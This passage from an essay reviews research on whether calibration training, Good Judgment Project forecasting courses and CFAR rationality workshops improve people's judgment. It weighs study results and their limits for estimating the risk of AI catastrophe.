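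- There is no model answer. In the racing case, a student who compared both graphs could see that the engine would fail. Nobody has a second graph for AI catastrophe, and careful people who look for evidence against their own view may still end up far apart. The game also told players how biased each decision had been, and nothing comparable happens to someone who estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2040.
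- The delay can last years. The longest gap between training and test in the game studies was 12 weeks, whereas someone who attended one of CFAR's early workshops may be using its techniques more than a decade later. Graduate training might last that long, but it takes years and graduates go on using it at work. A workshop lasts a few days, and its effect could fade unless people keep practising.
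- Many people have strong prior commitments. The students had no stake in an imaginary racing team and could change their minds at no cost. Someone who has spent ten years warning about AI, or building it, could lose friends, income or a reputation. The national risk analysts whom Heerma van Voss and colleagues trained come closest, since some of the questions came from their own field, but giving an unbiased answer cost them nothing either.

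## Training people to match confidence to accuracy

Calibration training is more like judging AI risk than most bias training is, because trainees practise giving probabilities and then find out how often they were right. A few hours of training makes overconfident people less confident. It is much less clear whether they learn when to be less confident, or whether they stay well calibrated when the subject changes.

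### How a calibration exercise works

Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, describe a commercial online course that takes three to four hours. By the end of it, a trainee answers a true-or-false question like this:

1. She reads a statement, such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus", and decides whether it is true.
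2. She gives her confidence in that answer, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certainty). Suppose she says 80%.
3. She imagines choosing between two ways to win $1,000. She can bet that her answer is right, or spin a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If she would rather spin the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her number. If she would rather bet on her answer, she should raise it.
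4. She supposes that her answer is wrong, thinks of plausible reasons why, and adjusts the number again.
5. After 10 or 20 questions, she sees the correct answers and compares her average confidence with the share she got right. If her confidence averaged 80% and she got 13 out of 20 right (65%), she was overconfident by 15 percentage points.

Trainees answer other questions with a range. For example, a trainee asked when Shakespeare was born gives an earliest and a latest year, chosen so that she is 90% sure he was born between them. If she is well calibrated, about 18 of every 20 such ranges will contain the answer. Most people's ranges are much too narrow, so the course tells trainees to start with an extremely wide range and narrow it.

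A forecast about AI may be a probability, such as the chance that a government will pass a certain law by next year, or a range, such as the years in which someone expects AI to become able to do a certain job.

### Early gains and what they consist of

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. Trainees improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

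In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that the average overconfidence of 12 of the trainees fell from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0, and their calibration error fell from 0.015 to 0.005. This removed most of their calibration error but improved their Brier score by only 0.01. Because the learning was so fast, Koriat and colleagues think the trainees mostly learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported.

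The gain seems to have lasted. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, retested 15 of their trainees three months to a year later on 500 questions about geography and history. Untrained people were overconfident by 5.7 points on average, while the trainees were underconfident by 2.9. Untrained people claimed to be 100% sure of 22% of their answers and were wrong about 15% of those, compared with 10% and 4% for trainees. The delay was longer than in any of the training-game experiments, but the comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited the untrained group separately and some of the original trainees did not come back.

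The retest also showed that trainees were no better than untrained people at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of the questions. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones because their confidence changes too little with difficulty. For every 10-point rise in the share of questions they got right, the trainees' confidence rose by only about 3 points. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the trainees may have done well partly by luck, because the adjustment they had learned happened to suit the new test. They got 68% of its questions right, compared with 67% in their last training session.

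Eight people who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, also took the test. All eight were underconfident, by 6.8 points on average, apparently because they were trying too hard to avoid overconfidence.

### Lower confidence or better self-monitoring?

Kelly and Mandel's experiment suggests that modern courses have the same problem. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before the online course and again afterwards, usually within a few days. Each test had 20 true-or-false questions and 20 range questions about the populations of large cities, whereas the course used general-knowledge questions.

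The analysts' ranges were much better calibrated after the course, though still too narrow. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Average overconfidence across both kinds of question fell from 21 points to 1, but it ended close to zero because the remaining overconfidence in the ranges offset the underconfidence in the true-or-false answers. If the analysts had become better at sensing how much they knew, those who improved more on one kind of question should have tended to improve more on the other, but they did not.

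A made-up example shows how a general lowering of confidence produces this result. An analyst answers a set of hard questions and a set of easy ones, takes a course, and learns to take 10 points off her confidence every time:

| | Share right | Confidence before | Error before | Confidence after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 60% | 75% | 15 too high | 65% | 5 too high |
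| Easy questions | 90% | 80% | 10 too low | 70% | 20 too low |

After the course, her overconfidence on the hard questions is down by two-thirds, but her underconfidence on the easy ones has doubled. A researcher who used only one set would see only the improvement or only the harm. Across both sets, the average size of her errors is unchanged. If she had become better at monitoring herself, she would have lowered her confidence on the hard questions and raised it on the easy ones.

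Kelly and Mandel had no untrained group, so some of the change could have come from taking a similar test twice. But practice alone is unlikely to explain why people became worse on one kind of question. A better explanation is that the course materials covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence, and that the exercise of supposing an answer is wrong gives people reasons to lower their confidence even when it is already too low. A course that gave equal attention to underconfidence might do better.

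Kelly and Mandel point to earlier research on more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were also underconfident. A course that makes trainees like these even more hesitant could make their reports less useful, even if their scores on range questions improve.

### Calibration and knowledge of the subject

Adjusting confidence doesn't help anyone distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested whether calibration and discrimination need separate training. Their participants were 84 psychology students who knew little about art history. The students looked at 100 slides of artworks, half of them hard to date and half easy, and gave the probability that each came from the later of two periods. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups:

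- One group received feedback on their confidence. Each student saw a graph of their own calibration and got a few minutes of individual advice, mainly about avoiding extreme probabilities.
- Another group had a half-hour lecture on the features of each period, followed by a practice quiz.
- A control group did an unrelated task.

Everyone then judged another 100 slides. On the hard slides, the averages changed as follows:

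| | Confidence feedback | Art history lesson | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Share right | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Feedback on confidence reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. Students in that group mostly stopped answering 0% or 100% and instead gave probabilities between 30% and 70%. Their Brier score improved but was still slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% for every hard slide. Only the students who had learned some art history did better than 0.25.

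On the easy slides, students who heard the lecture got more right, but their overconfidence rose from 4 points to 11. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecture presented the features of each period as firm rules, so students thought they had learned more than they had. They got no feedback on their own accuracy, so they had no way to notice the mistake.

Someone who knows little about AI is like these students before the lesson. Calibration training might persuade them to say 60% where they used to say 90%, which is more honest but doesn't help them tell which predictions are more likely to come true. Reading about how companies train and test AI systems probably would help, but it could also make them overconfident, especially if what they read presents disputed claims as settled. Stone and Opel recommend combining instruction in the subject with feedback on confidence, and that seems right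 for AI too. But their experiment took about two hours, so it can't show how long either effect lasts.

### From general knowledge to other subjects

Most calibration courses use general knowledge questions because anyone can attempt them and the answers are easy to check. These courses are useful for judging AI risk only if the skill carries over. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training experiments, people improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. Koriat and colleagues add that the improvement did not carry over to tasks where people gave probabilities in the same way about different content.

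*Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested whether calibration training on general knowledge carries over to a professional subject. The 54 participants, who were students and recent graduates in petroleum engineering, gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer to each question. After a first set of general-knowledge questions, 25 of them received an emailed document that showed how overconfident they had been and advised them on how to improve. Everyone then took a second general-knowledge test and one on petroleum engineering, with questions such as how many times stiffer one kind of rock is than coal.

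On general knowledge, the trained group's ranges contained the right answer 42% of the time before the feedback and 59% afterwards, a large gain but still well short of 80%. On the petroleum questions the figure was about 50%, almost the same as for people who had received no feedback.

Babadimas and colleagues point out that 50% is better than the 42% the trained group started with, which would mean about half of the gain transferred. The comparison with the untrained group is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on the two tests being equally hard. But with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a partial transfer. The researchers also moved two people into the untrained group because they seemed not to have read the feedback, which makes the comparison less reliable.

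Babadimas and colleagues suggest that trainees failed to recognise that the skill applied to the engineering questions. People may think differently about their own field than about trivia, so a question about rock doesn't remind them of advice they were given for questions about the Nile. The researchers did not test this, but they propose telling some trainees that the advice also applies to the engineering questions. If they are right, the skill is even less likely to carry over to judgments about AI risk. The engineering questions asked for 80% ranges in exactly the same format as the training, but a conversation about whether AI will escape human control offers no such clue.

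Retention looked worse in the same experiment than in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's retest. Before the experiment, 31 of the participants had taken a course that taught calibration, but they were about as overconfident as everyone else. Babadimas and colleagues suspect that these participants had not kept practising.

A more recent study, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had more encouraging results. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice ran a forecasting tournament on American college football in which 153 business students each made 52 forecasts over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of training with the more challenging version of the app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and the Brier score. The training was generic, so the researchers see its effect on football forecasts as a sign of transfer. Forecasting football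 also resembles forecasting AI in an important way that answering trivia does not, because nobody knows the answer yet.

The evidence comes from matching, which compares trained and untrained people who are alike on the characteristics researchers recorded. Matching cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded. If the students who put more effort into the training also cared more about football or took the tournament more seriously, they might have forecast better without any training. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the result only a proof of concept.

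In *Takeaways From Calibration Training*, Olli, who writes on LessWrong, describes practising alone on about 500 questions. Olli became well calibrated at some confidence levels (75% of the answers given 80% confidence were right) but felt less calibrated after switching to a different kind of question, and needed practice and feedback to recover. Olli also gave ten everyday events a two-thirds chance, and only three happened. On reflection, Olli had chosen two-thirds whenever no good way to think about the question came to mind. One person's experience proves little, but many people asked for a probability of AI catastrophe also lack a good way to think about the question.

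### Questions that resolve in decades or never

The Behavioural Insights Team compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit, feedback and repetition. Questions about AI catastrophe offer no feedback, so any skill has to come from practice on other questions. Such practice can teach people what an 80% chance means and how often they are wrong when they feel certain. Both lessons are useful to anyone completely sure that AI will or will not cause a catastrophe.

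Training people to match confidence to accuracy doesn't show them which way to correct a particular estimate. Someone who gives a 2% chance of catastrophe is 98% confident that there won't be one. If a course has taught them to take 10 points off their confidence, they will now say 12%, six times as much as before. Someone who starts at 90% and does the same will say 80%. Neither has learned anything about AI, and the correction is an improvement only if they were overconfident about this question. That is difficult to assume, because the results on hard and easy questions show that the right correction depends on the kind of question, and nobody has a record of answers to questions like this one.

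Small probabilities are also harder to train. The course that Kelly and Mandel tested mostly has trainees give their confidence in steps of 10 points, so they get no practice in telling a 1% chance from a 4% chance. Even with finer steps, feedback would come slowly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events whose true chance is 3%. About one time in five, at most one of the events will happen, and the forecaster's estimate will look accurate or even too high.

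*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) describes a mathematical limit on when people should expect their own probabilities to be well calibrated. People who learn the result of each event before judging the next can always expect good calibration. Without that feedback, they can expect it for a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the main method of controlling AI systems will fail, and that ten kinds of accident will all happen if it fails and none will if it works. They should give each accident a 30% chance, but those estimates will look badly calibrated whether the method fails or works, even if 30% was the best possible estimate. Many long-range forecasts about AI depend on shared assumptions in this way, especially about how fast the technology will advance.

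Feedback clearly helps overconfident people on questions with quick answers, so Kadane and Lichtenstein are too pessimistic about such questions when they suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. The most useful practice for judging AI risk is probably on AI questions that resolve within months, since people can then learn how they err on this subject and not just on trivia. Whether people who do well on those questions also judge the risk of catastrophe well is a separate problem.

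Considering the opposite, the procedure that made the car experts less prone to anchoring, needs no feedback. Koriat and colleagues tested a similar exercise on 73 volunteers, who answered ten general-knowledge questions normally and then ten more after writing down every reason they could find for and against each possible answer. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, about as large an improvement as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff achieved with 11 sessions of feedback. In a second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote a single reason for or against it. Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration, though by less than the full list had, and writing a reason for it made no difference. Because the volunteers were overconfident at the start, the experiments don't show how the exercise would affect someone who was underconfident.

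## Forecasting training in geopolitical tournaments

In the Good Judgment Project, a course of less than an hour improved volunteers' forecasts of world events by 6% to 12% in each of four years. This is the best evidence that training improves judgment, because the volunteers forecast real events for months at a time instead of answering test questions. However, training explains only a small part of why superforecasters were so accurate.

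### How the project tested training

The Good Judgment Project competed against four other university teams in four yearly tournaments, each lasting about eight to ten months. Each year, its volunteers chose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental ballistic missile by a certain date. They gave a probability for each question they chose and could change it until the question closed. The project scored the forecast that stood on each day, using the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, and averaged the daily scores.

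*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the training experiment. The project randomly assigned volunteers to take a course or to receive no training. Volunteers in both groups could see their own scores and ranks, and received up to $250 for answering enough questions, regardless of accuracy. The experiment therefore measured what a course adds to months of practice with feedback.

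### What the course taught

In the first year the project tried two courses, which took about 45 minutes according to Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The scenario course taught people to imagine more possible futures and question their assumptions. The probability course taught them to start from past cases, average several estimates and watch for biases such as overconfidence. Later years had a single course, and by the third year it consisted of ten guidelines with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW:

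| | Guideline |
|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes |
| H | Hunt for the right information |
| A | Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate |
| M | Mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Post-mortem analysis of past forecasts |
| S | Select the right questions to answer |
| K | Know the power players and their preferences |
| N | Norms and protocols of institutions |
| O | Other perspectives should inform forecasts |
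| W | Wildcards, accidents and black swans (rare, surprising events) |

The first six are about reasoning with probabilities and the last four are about politics. A comparison class, or reference class, is a set of past cases similar to the one being forecast. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened, and it serves as a starting estimate.

On September 1, 2011, the project asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. A forecaster could work through the question like this:

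1. She looks up how often such confrontations happened in earlier four-month periods. The answer is about one period in five, so she starts at 20%, as the project's best forecasters did.
2. She lowers the estimate as time passes. If the risk is spread evenly and nothing has happened by November 1, half the period is left and the chance is 1 − √0.8, or about 11%. The best forecasters also lowered their estimates gradually.
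3. She adjusts for news. Suppose she reads that one country is sending more patrol boats, and she thinks such news is twice as likely before a deadly clash as at other times. An 11% chance is odds of about 0.12 to 1. Doubling the odds gives 0.24 to 1, or about 19%.
4. She averages her estimate with others. If a statistical model that she trusts equally gives 13%, she settles on 16%.

On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored badly on this question, averaging 1.44, which was worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. But forecasting a low probability was still reasonable. If one in five such events happens, a forecaster who always says 20% will average 0.32, compared with 0.50 for one who always says 50%.

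The first step depends on choosing a suitable reference class. Chang and colleagues point out that US intelligence assessments before the 2003 invasion of Iraq never mentioned how many countries had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of countries had nuclear weapons, 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and in the Middle East the figure was 17%. Any of these numbers was a reason to doubt a near-certain conclusion. But Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so countries with a similar history would have been a better class, with a higher base rate. The choice is harder for an AI catastrophe, which has no past cases.

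### The gain in each year

Chang and colleagues report these average Brier scores for people who worked alone, with the number of people in brackets:

| | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, probability course | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| Year 1, scenario course | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% |
| Year 2 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| Year 3 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
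| Year 4 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

In their description of year 4, they accidentally swap the two groups, which makes the trained group look worse. The scores in their table clearly show that it did better.

Adjusted for question difficulty, the gains were about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 in the trials of bias training. A randomly chosen trained forecaster would have beaten an untrained one about 66% of the time in the second year and 58% in the fourth. In absolute terms, the improvement is small. On yes/no questions, the first year's gain is like always giving the right answer a 56% chance instead of 54%.

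Trained forecasters were ahead at both the beginning and the end of each year, so the benefit lasted much longer than the 12 weeks over which researchers followed players of the bias games. This is good evidence for the second premise, although volunteers could go back to the course material during the year, which may explain some of the benefit.

### What trained forecasters did differently

Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and discrimination. In Stone and Opel's art experiment, feedback on confidence improved only calibration. The forecasting course may have done more because it also taught people how to find useful information, starting with the base rate. Trained forecasters were still somewhat overconfident.

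Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used a statistical model to divide forecasters' errors into bias, lack of information, and noise. Bias is a tendency to rate change as too likely or too unlikely. Noise is variation in forecasts unrelated to what will happen, as when someone says 30% on Monday and 50% on Friday although nothing relevant has changed.

The course's designers meant to reduce bias, but almost all the benefit came from reducing noise. In forecasts made 30 days before a question resolved, noise reduction improved the Brier score by 6.2% and bias reduction improved it by 0.8%, while better information contributed nothing. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the course helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers, for example by making them notice that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% means only 9 to 1. Their model counts overconfidence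 as noise, so the result is compatible with the improvement in calibration.

Trained people also made smaller changes to their forecasts, which statistically accounted for some of training's effect on accuracy. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), which used data from all four years, found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while the least skilled made rare, large ones or simply repeated their first estimate. Someone who moves from 25% to 45% and then to 9% may be overreacting to each piece of news.

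The evidence on individual guidelines is weaker because the project never tested them separately. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which guidelines they had used. Forecasts with "comparison classes" ticked had an average score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.37 when people explained a forecast without ticking any box. "Comparison classes" was the only guideline with a statistically clear link to better accuracy. "Post-mortem analysis" had the worst average, 1.04, probably because people do a post-mortem after a forecast has gone badly. The result for "comparison classes" may also reflect when people ticked the box. They may have done so mostly on questions where past cases were easy to find, and those questions may have been easier to answer. Starting from a base rate is sensible advice, but these scores don't show how much it helps.

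The political guidelines had no clear benefit. Gains from training were smaller in the two years after the project added the guidelines, but the volunteers and questions had also changed, so the smaller gains don't show that the guidelines did harm.

### Practice and effort

Taking part in an earlier year did not by itself make people more accurate. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both had an average score of 0.39 (lower is better). In the third, the veterans did slightly worse, at 0.36 compared with 0.33. This suggests that experience of making forecasts may not be enough to improve accuracy, even when people have scores to learn from.

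People who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, and trained people made more of them. In the first year, for example, they averaged 1.58 per question, compared with 1.35 for untrained people. The course may therefore have worked mainly by making people try harder. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is the one-hour training module publicly available?*, raises this objection and notes that Chang and colleagues don't give separate scores for people's first forecasts.

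Other results suggest that effort explains only part of the gain:

- In the first year, extra forecasts per question accounted for about a sixth of training's effect. Chang and colleagues say that this explanation held up in three of the four years, but their own tests support it clearly in only two.
- In the fourth year, trained people reported spending 3.7 hours a week on the tournament and untrained people 4.1, not a clear difference.
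- Mellers and colleagues found that trained people working alone were already ahead in the first week of a question, by 0.40 to 0.44 in the first year. Training still had an effect after they adjusted for when people first answered and how often they updated.

Chang and colleagues also found that people who scored higher on numeracy and reasoning tests made better forecasts but did not consistently gain more from training. The course seems to have helped a fairly wide range of these volunteers.

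### Dropouts and unusual volunteers

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they can become different if people leave. Chang and colleagues included only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. In the first year, the project assigned an average of 177 people to each group. They included 152 untrained people but only 119 and 113 from the two trained groups. If the course led less committed people to drop out, those who stayed would have been more motivated than the untrained group, and that difference in motivation would explain some of the apparent gain.

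This probably does not explain the whole result. In the second year, the project put slightly more than 200 people in each group and the analysis kept nearly all of them, yet the gain was the largest of the four. Mellers and colleagues also analyzed the first two years without the 30-question rule and found that training helped. Overall dropout was 7% in the first year and 3% in the second.

Dropout between years is another problem, because returning volunteers stayed in their old group. The second year's analysis covered 399 people, but the third year's included only 109 who had taken part before. Some had left, and the project had moved others into different groups. Among newcomers, whom this problem does not affect, training improved scores by 10% in the second year, 3% in the third and 7% in the fourth. None of these results is statistically clear alone, but together they are unlikely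 to be due to chance. A gain of about 7% is a more cautious estimate than the 12% in the best year.

The volunteers were also unusual. About 83% were men, roughly two-thirds had some postgraduate education, and *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes them as above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Many people who work on AI risk may be similar, so this matters less here than it would for a course aimed at the general public.

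The questions are a bigger limitation. In the first two years they stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* warns that the results may not apply to technological progress or to more distant events. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for predictions five years ahead. The training experiment is strong evidence about forecasts over a few months, but applying it to AI risk in 2040 requires assuming that the habits it taught still help.

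### How much of superforecasters' advantage comes from training

At the end of each year, the project selected the most accurate 2% of forecasters as superforecasters and invited them to work in elite teams. After the first year it chose 60 people, the top five from each of 12 groups, and put them in five teams. A former participant estimates in *The forecasting proficiency test* that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish skill from luck.

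Luck cannot explain most of the superforecasters' success. According to AI Impacts, about 70% kept their status from one year to the next. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that they did not fall back towards the average in either of the two years after their selection, whereas people chosen for lucky guesses would have.

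Mellers and colleagues' results for the second year give a rough idea of what training, teamwork and selection each contributed. These are average Brier scores for forecasts made at different stages of a question:

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, alone | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Trained, in an ordinary team | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
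| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, superforecasters were 0.20 better than untrained people working alone. Training accounted for 0.03 of that gap (15%), joining an ordinary team for 0.08 (40%), and the step up to superforecasters for 0.09 (45%). Training's share fell from 19% in the first week to 11% in the last. Satopää and colleagues, who used data from more years, also found that training was the smallest of the three steps.

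These shares are approximate, partly because they depend on the order of the steps. Untrained teams averaged 0.32 in the middle period and 0.16 in the last week, so training a team improved its score by 0.04 in the middle period and not at all in the last week. Some people in the untrained groups had taken the scenario course a year earlier, which would make training look less useful than it was.

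The last step combines selection with several other differences. Superforecasters worked with other excellent forecasters and made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The project did not randomly assign half of the top 2% to stay in ordinary teams, so nobody can tell how accurate superforecasters would have been there. Either way, a course graduate should not expect to forecast like a superforecaster, and the superforecasters' record should not count as evidence for the course.

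Their record also differs from that of the project's official forecasts, which combined many people's answers and gave more weight to forecasters with better records. AI Impacts reports that these combined forecasts beat a simple average of ordinary forecasters by more than 60%. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. One person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, but errors that everyone shares remain. Averaging can make a group's forecast much better without improving anyone's judgment.

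### Tests since the tournaments

No later experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to forecasting training and then scored months of their forecasts about world events. The football tournament run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues comes closest, but it relied on matching similar students.

Good Judgment (2023), the company that grew out of the project, advertises that people who took its two-day workshop went from 8% less accurate than the crowd on its forecasting website to 9% more accurate. This comparison had no control group. Participants made 1,563 forecasts before the workshop and 6,989 after it, so they may have improved because they were updating more often or had become more interested in forecasting.

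Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over 40 countries. The officials were overconfident, and two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) explains that the training showed them data on patterns of overconfidence. Two minutes is enough time to persuade people to be less sure but hardly enough to teach them to find a base rate, so the improvement probably resembles that from calibration training more than that from the tournament course.

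Help from an AI assistant can improve a person's forecasts without training the person. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, found that assistants built on large language models improved people's forecasts. They tested one assistant designed to give good forecasting advice and another designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates.

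## What rationality workshops have shown

A year after attending a CFAR workshop, participants said they were somewhat happier, more conscientious and better at finishing projects. CFAR does not appear to have tested whether they also forecast more accurately.

### What a workshop teaches

The Good Judgment Project's course took less than an hour and had one aim, better forecasts. A CFAR workshop takes four and a half days, with about eight hours of classes a day for roughly 25 people. The curriculum that CFAR describes covers goals and habits as well as beliefs. Its techniques include:

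- Inner simulator: checking what you really expect to happen. Someone who says she will finish a report by Friday might imagine reaching Friday without it, and notice that she wouldn't be surprised.
- Trigger-action plans: attaching a small action to a cue, such as writing down the day's main task on sitting down at a desk.
- Goal factoring: listing what you want from an activity and looking for better ways to get each thing.
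- Resolve cycles: working on a problem for five minutes by the clock before calling it impossible.
- Double crux: searching with someone you disagree with for the question that divides you.

A participant's account, *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, describes classes of six to ten people. In the participant's favourite classes, the instructor gave examples for about 20 minutes, then people practised in pairs for about 40.

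The workshops also aim to help people make friends, because Salamon thinks that friendship and clear thinking support each other. In CFAR's update at the end of 2025, she says that many guests made friends there for the first time since college.

A workshop can change people in ways that have little to do with its techniques. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Dan Keys, then a research associate at CFAR, mentions a conversation with another participant, a new friend, or coming to see oneself as someone who attends rationality workshops. Keys counts all of these as effects of the workshop. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to go, but it means that even a perfect trial of the whole workshop would not show which techniques work.

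### The randomised trial of 2012

In summer 2012 CFAR decided at random whether to admit some of its applicants. It surveyed both groups before the workshops and about a year later, and also surveyed their friends about them. Keys reports that the workshop increased emotional stability and general self-efficacy, people's belief that they can solve the problems they face.

Keys calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. He also warns that the trial measured many outcomes. With many outcomes, some are likely to improve by chance, and in a small trial the improvements that stand out tend to look larger than they are. CFAR did not write up the full results at the time because it thought the trial was too small to be informative, but later called that decision a mistake.

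In the trial, CFAR tried to measure how well people form beliefs by interviewing participants about intellectual topics before the workshops and scoring their answers. The scores were unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so CFAR did not repeat the interviews afterwards. The trial therefore had a proper control group but no before-and-after comparison of the quality of people's reasoning.

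### The 2015 study

CFAR's larger study had no control group. CFAR asked everyone who came to a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 to complete one survey about a week beforehand and another about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first, 135 took the second. These are some of the changes, in standard deviations of the answers before the workshop:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Planning projects and getting them done | 0.45 |
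| Finding that emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work, study or career | 0.36 |
| How often people find a useful new technique | 0.34 |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 |
| Income | 0.05 (not clear) |
| Openness to experience | 0.01 (not clear) |
| Hours worked | −0.10 (not clear) |

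A change of 0.36 standard deviations would move an average participant to about the 64th percentile of the group's pre-workshop scores. Of the 24 measures in the full results, 13 improved by a statistically significant amount, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant result. Participants' answers changed, but these results don't show that the workshop caused the change.

The study measured well-being, personality, behaviour and productivity, but not forecasting accuracy. Keys says it did not focus on how well people form beliefs.

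The study did include four short tests of reasoning. Half of the participants answered each test before the workshop and the other half afterwards, so that nobody saw a question twice. This left about 60 people in each group. Keys could not detect a clear bias in the sample on calibration, anchoring or framing (being swayed by a question's wording), so there was no detectable bias for the workshop to reduce.

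The last test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she is not, married Jack is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell. The share of participants who got this right rose from 34% before the workshop to 43% afterwards. With so few people, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 26.

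These tests are not evidence that workshops fail to reduce bias. Even if the workshop worked as well as the average course in the 54 trials of bias training, a test with 60 people in each group would detect the effect only about 30% of the time.

### Other explanations for the changes

Regression to the mean could produce improvements even if the workshop had no effect. Suppose someone's satisfaction with work is usually about 6 out of 10 but drops to 4 for a few months, and she signs up because she feels stuck. A year later she will probably be back near 6 whether or not she attended.

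Keys replies that many people sign up months ahead, which gives them time to recover before the first survey. He also asked CFAR's staff, without telling them why, whether participants tend to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives. Five replied, and their answers ranged from −4 to 3 on a scale from −10 (low) to 10 (high), with an average just above zero. The guesses of five staff members are weak evidence either way.

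A smaller worry is that people who got nothing out of a workshop may not bother with its survey. If the 61 people who didn't reply had not changed, the gain in satisfaction with work would be 0.25 instead of 0.36. The first tenth of people to reply had improved about three times as much as the others, as one would expect if enthusiasts answer first. But when CFAR pressed people from the last two workshops until 88% of them had replied, their average improvement was the same as in the whole sample.

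Wishful self-report is harder to rule out. CFAR charged $3,900 for a workshop in those years, which gave those who paid it a reason to believe the workshop was worth it. Keys also puts less trust in what participants said about planning for obstacles and about their emotions being helpful, because the workshop taught that both are desirable. Those answers contributed to the two largest changes in the table. Income and hours worked, which are less open to wishful answers, did not clearly change. The share of people in a romantic relationship did rise, from 58% to 67%, but the average participant was 27, and some would have found a partner that year anyway.

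Participants might also have been improving steadily without the workshop. Keys argues against this, noting that people who took the second survey later had improved no more than those who took it after about six months. This is a good argument against steady growth but not against regression to the mean, which could be complete within six months.

CFAR chose this design because a randomised trial would have meant keeping people who wanted to attend away for a year, and because it could study many more people without that requirement. Keys adds that a control group who stayed at home would not solve the problem of wishful answers, since only people who attended have a workshop to justify. He is right, but such a group would have controlled for regression to the mean and ordinary growth. CFAR also considered the cheaper option of surveying similar people who had not attended, but decided against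 it.

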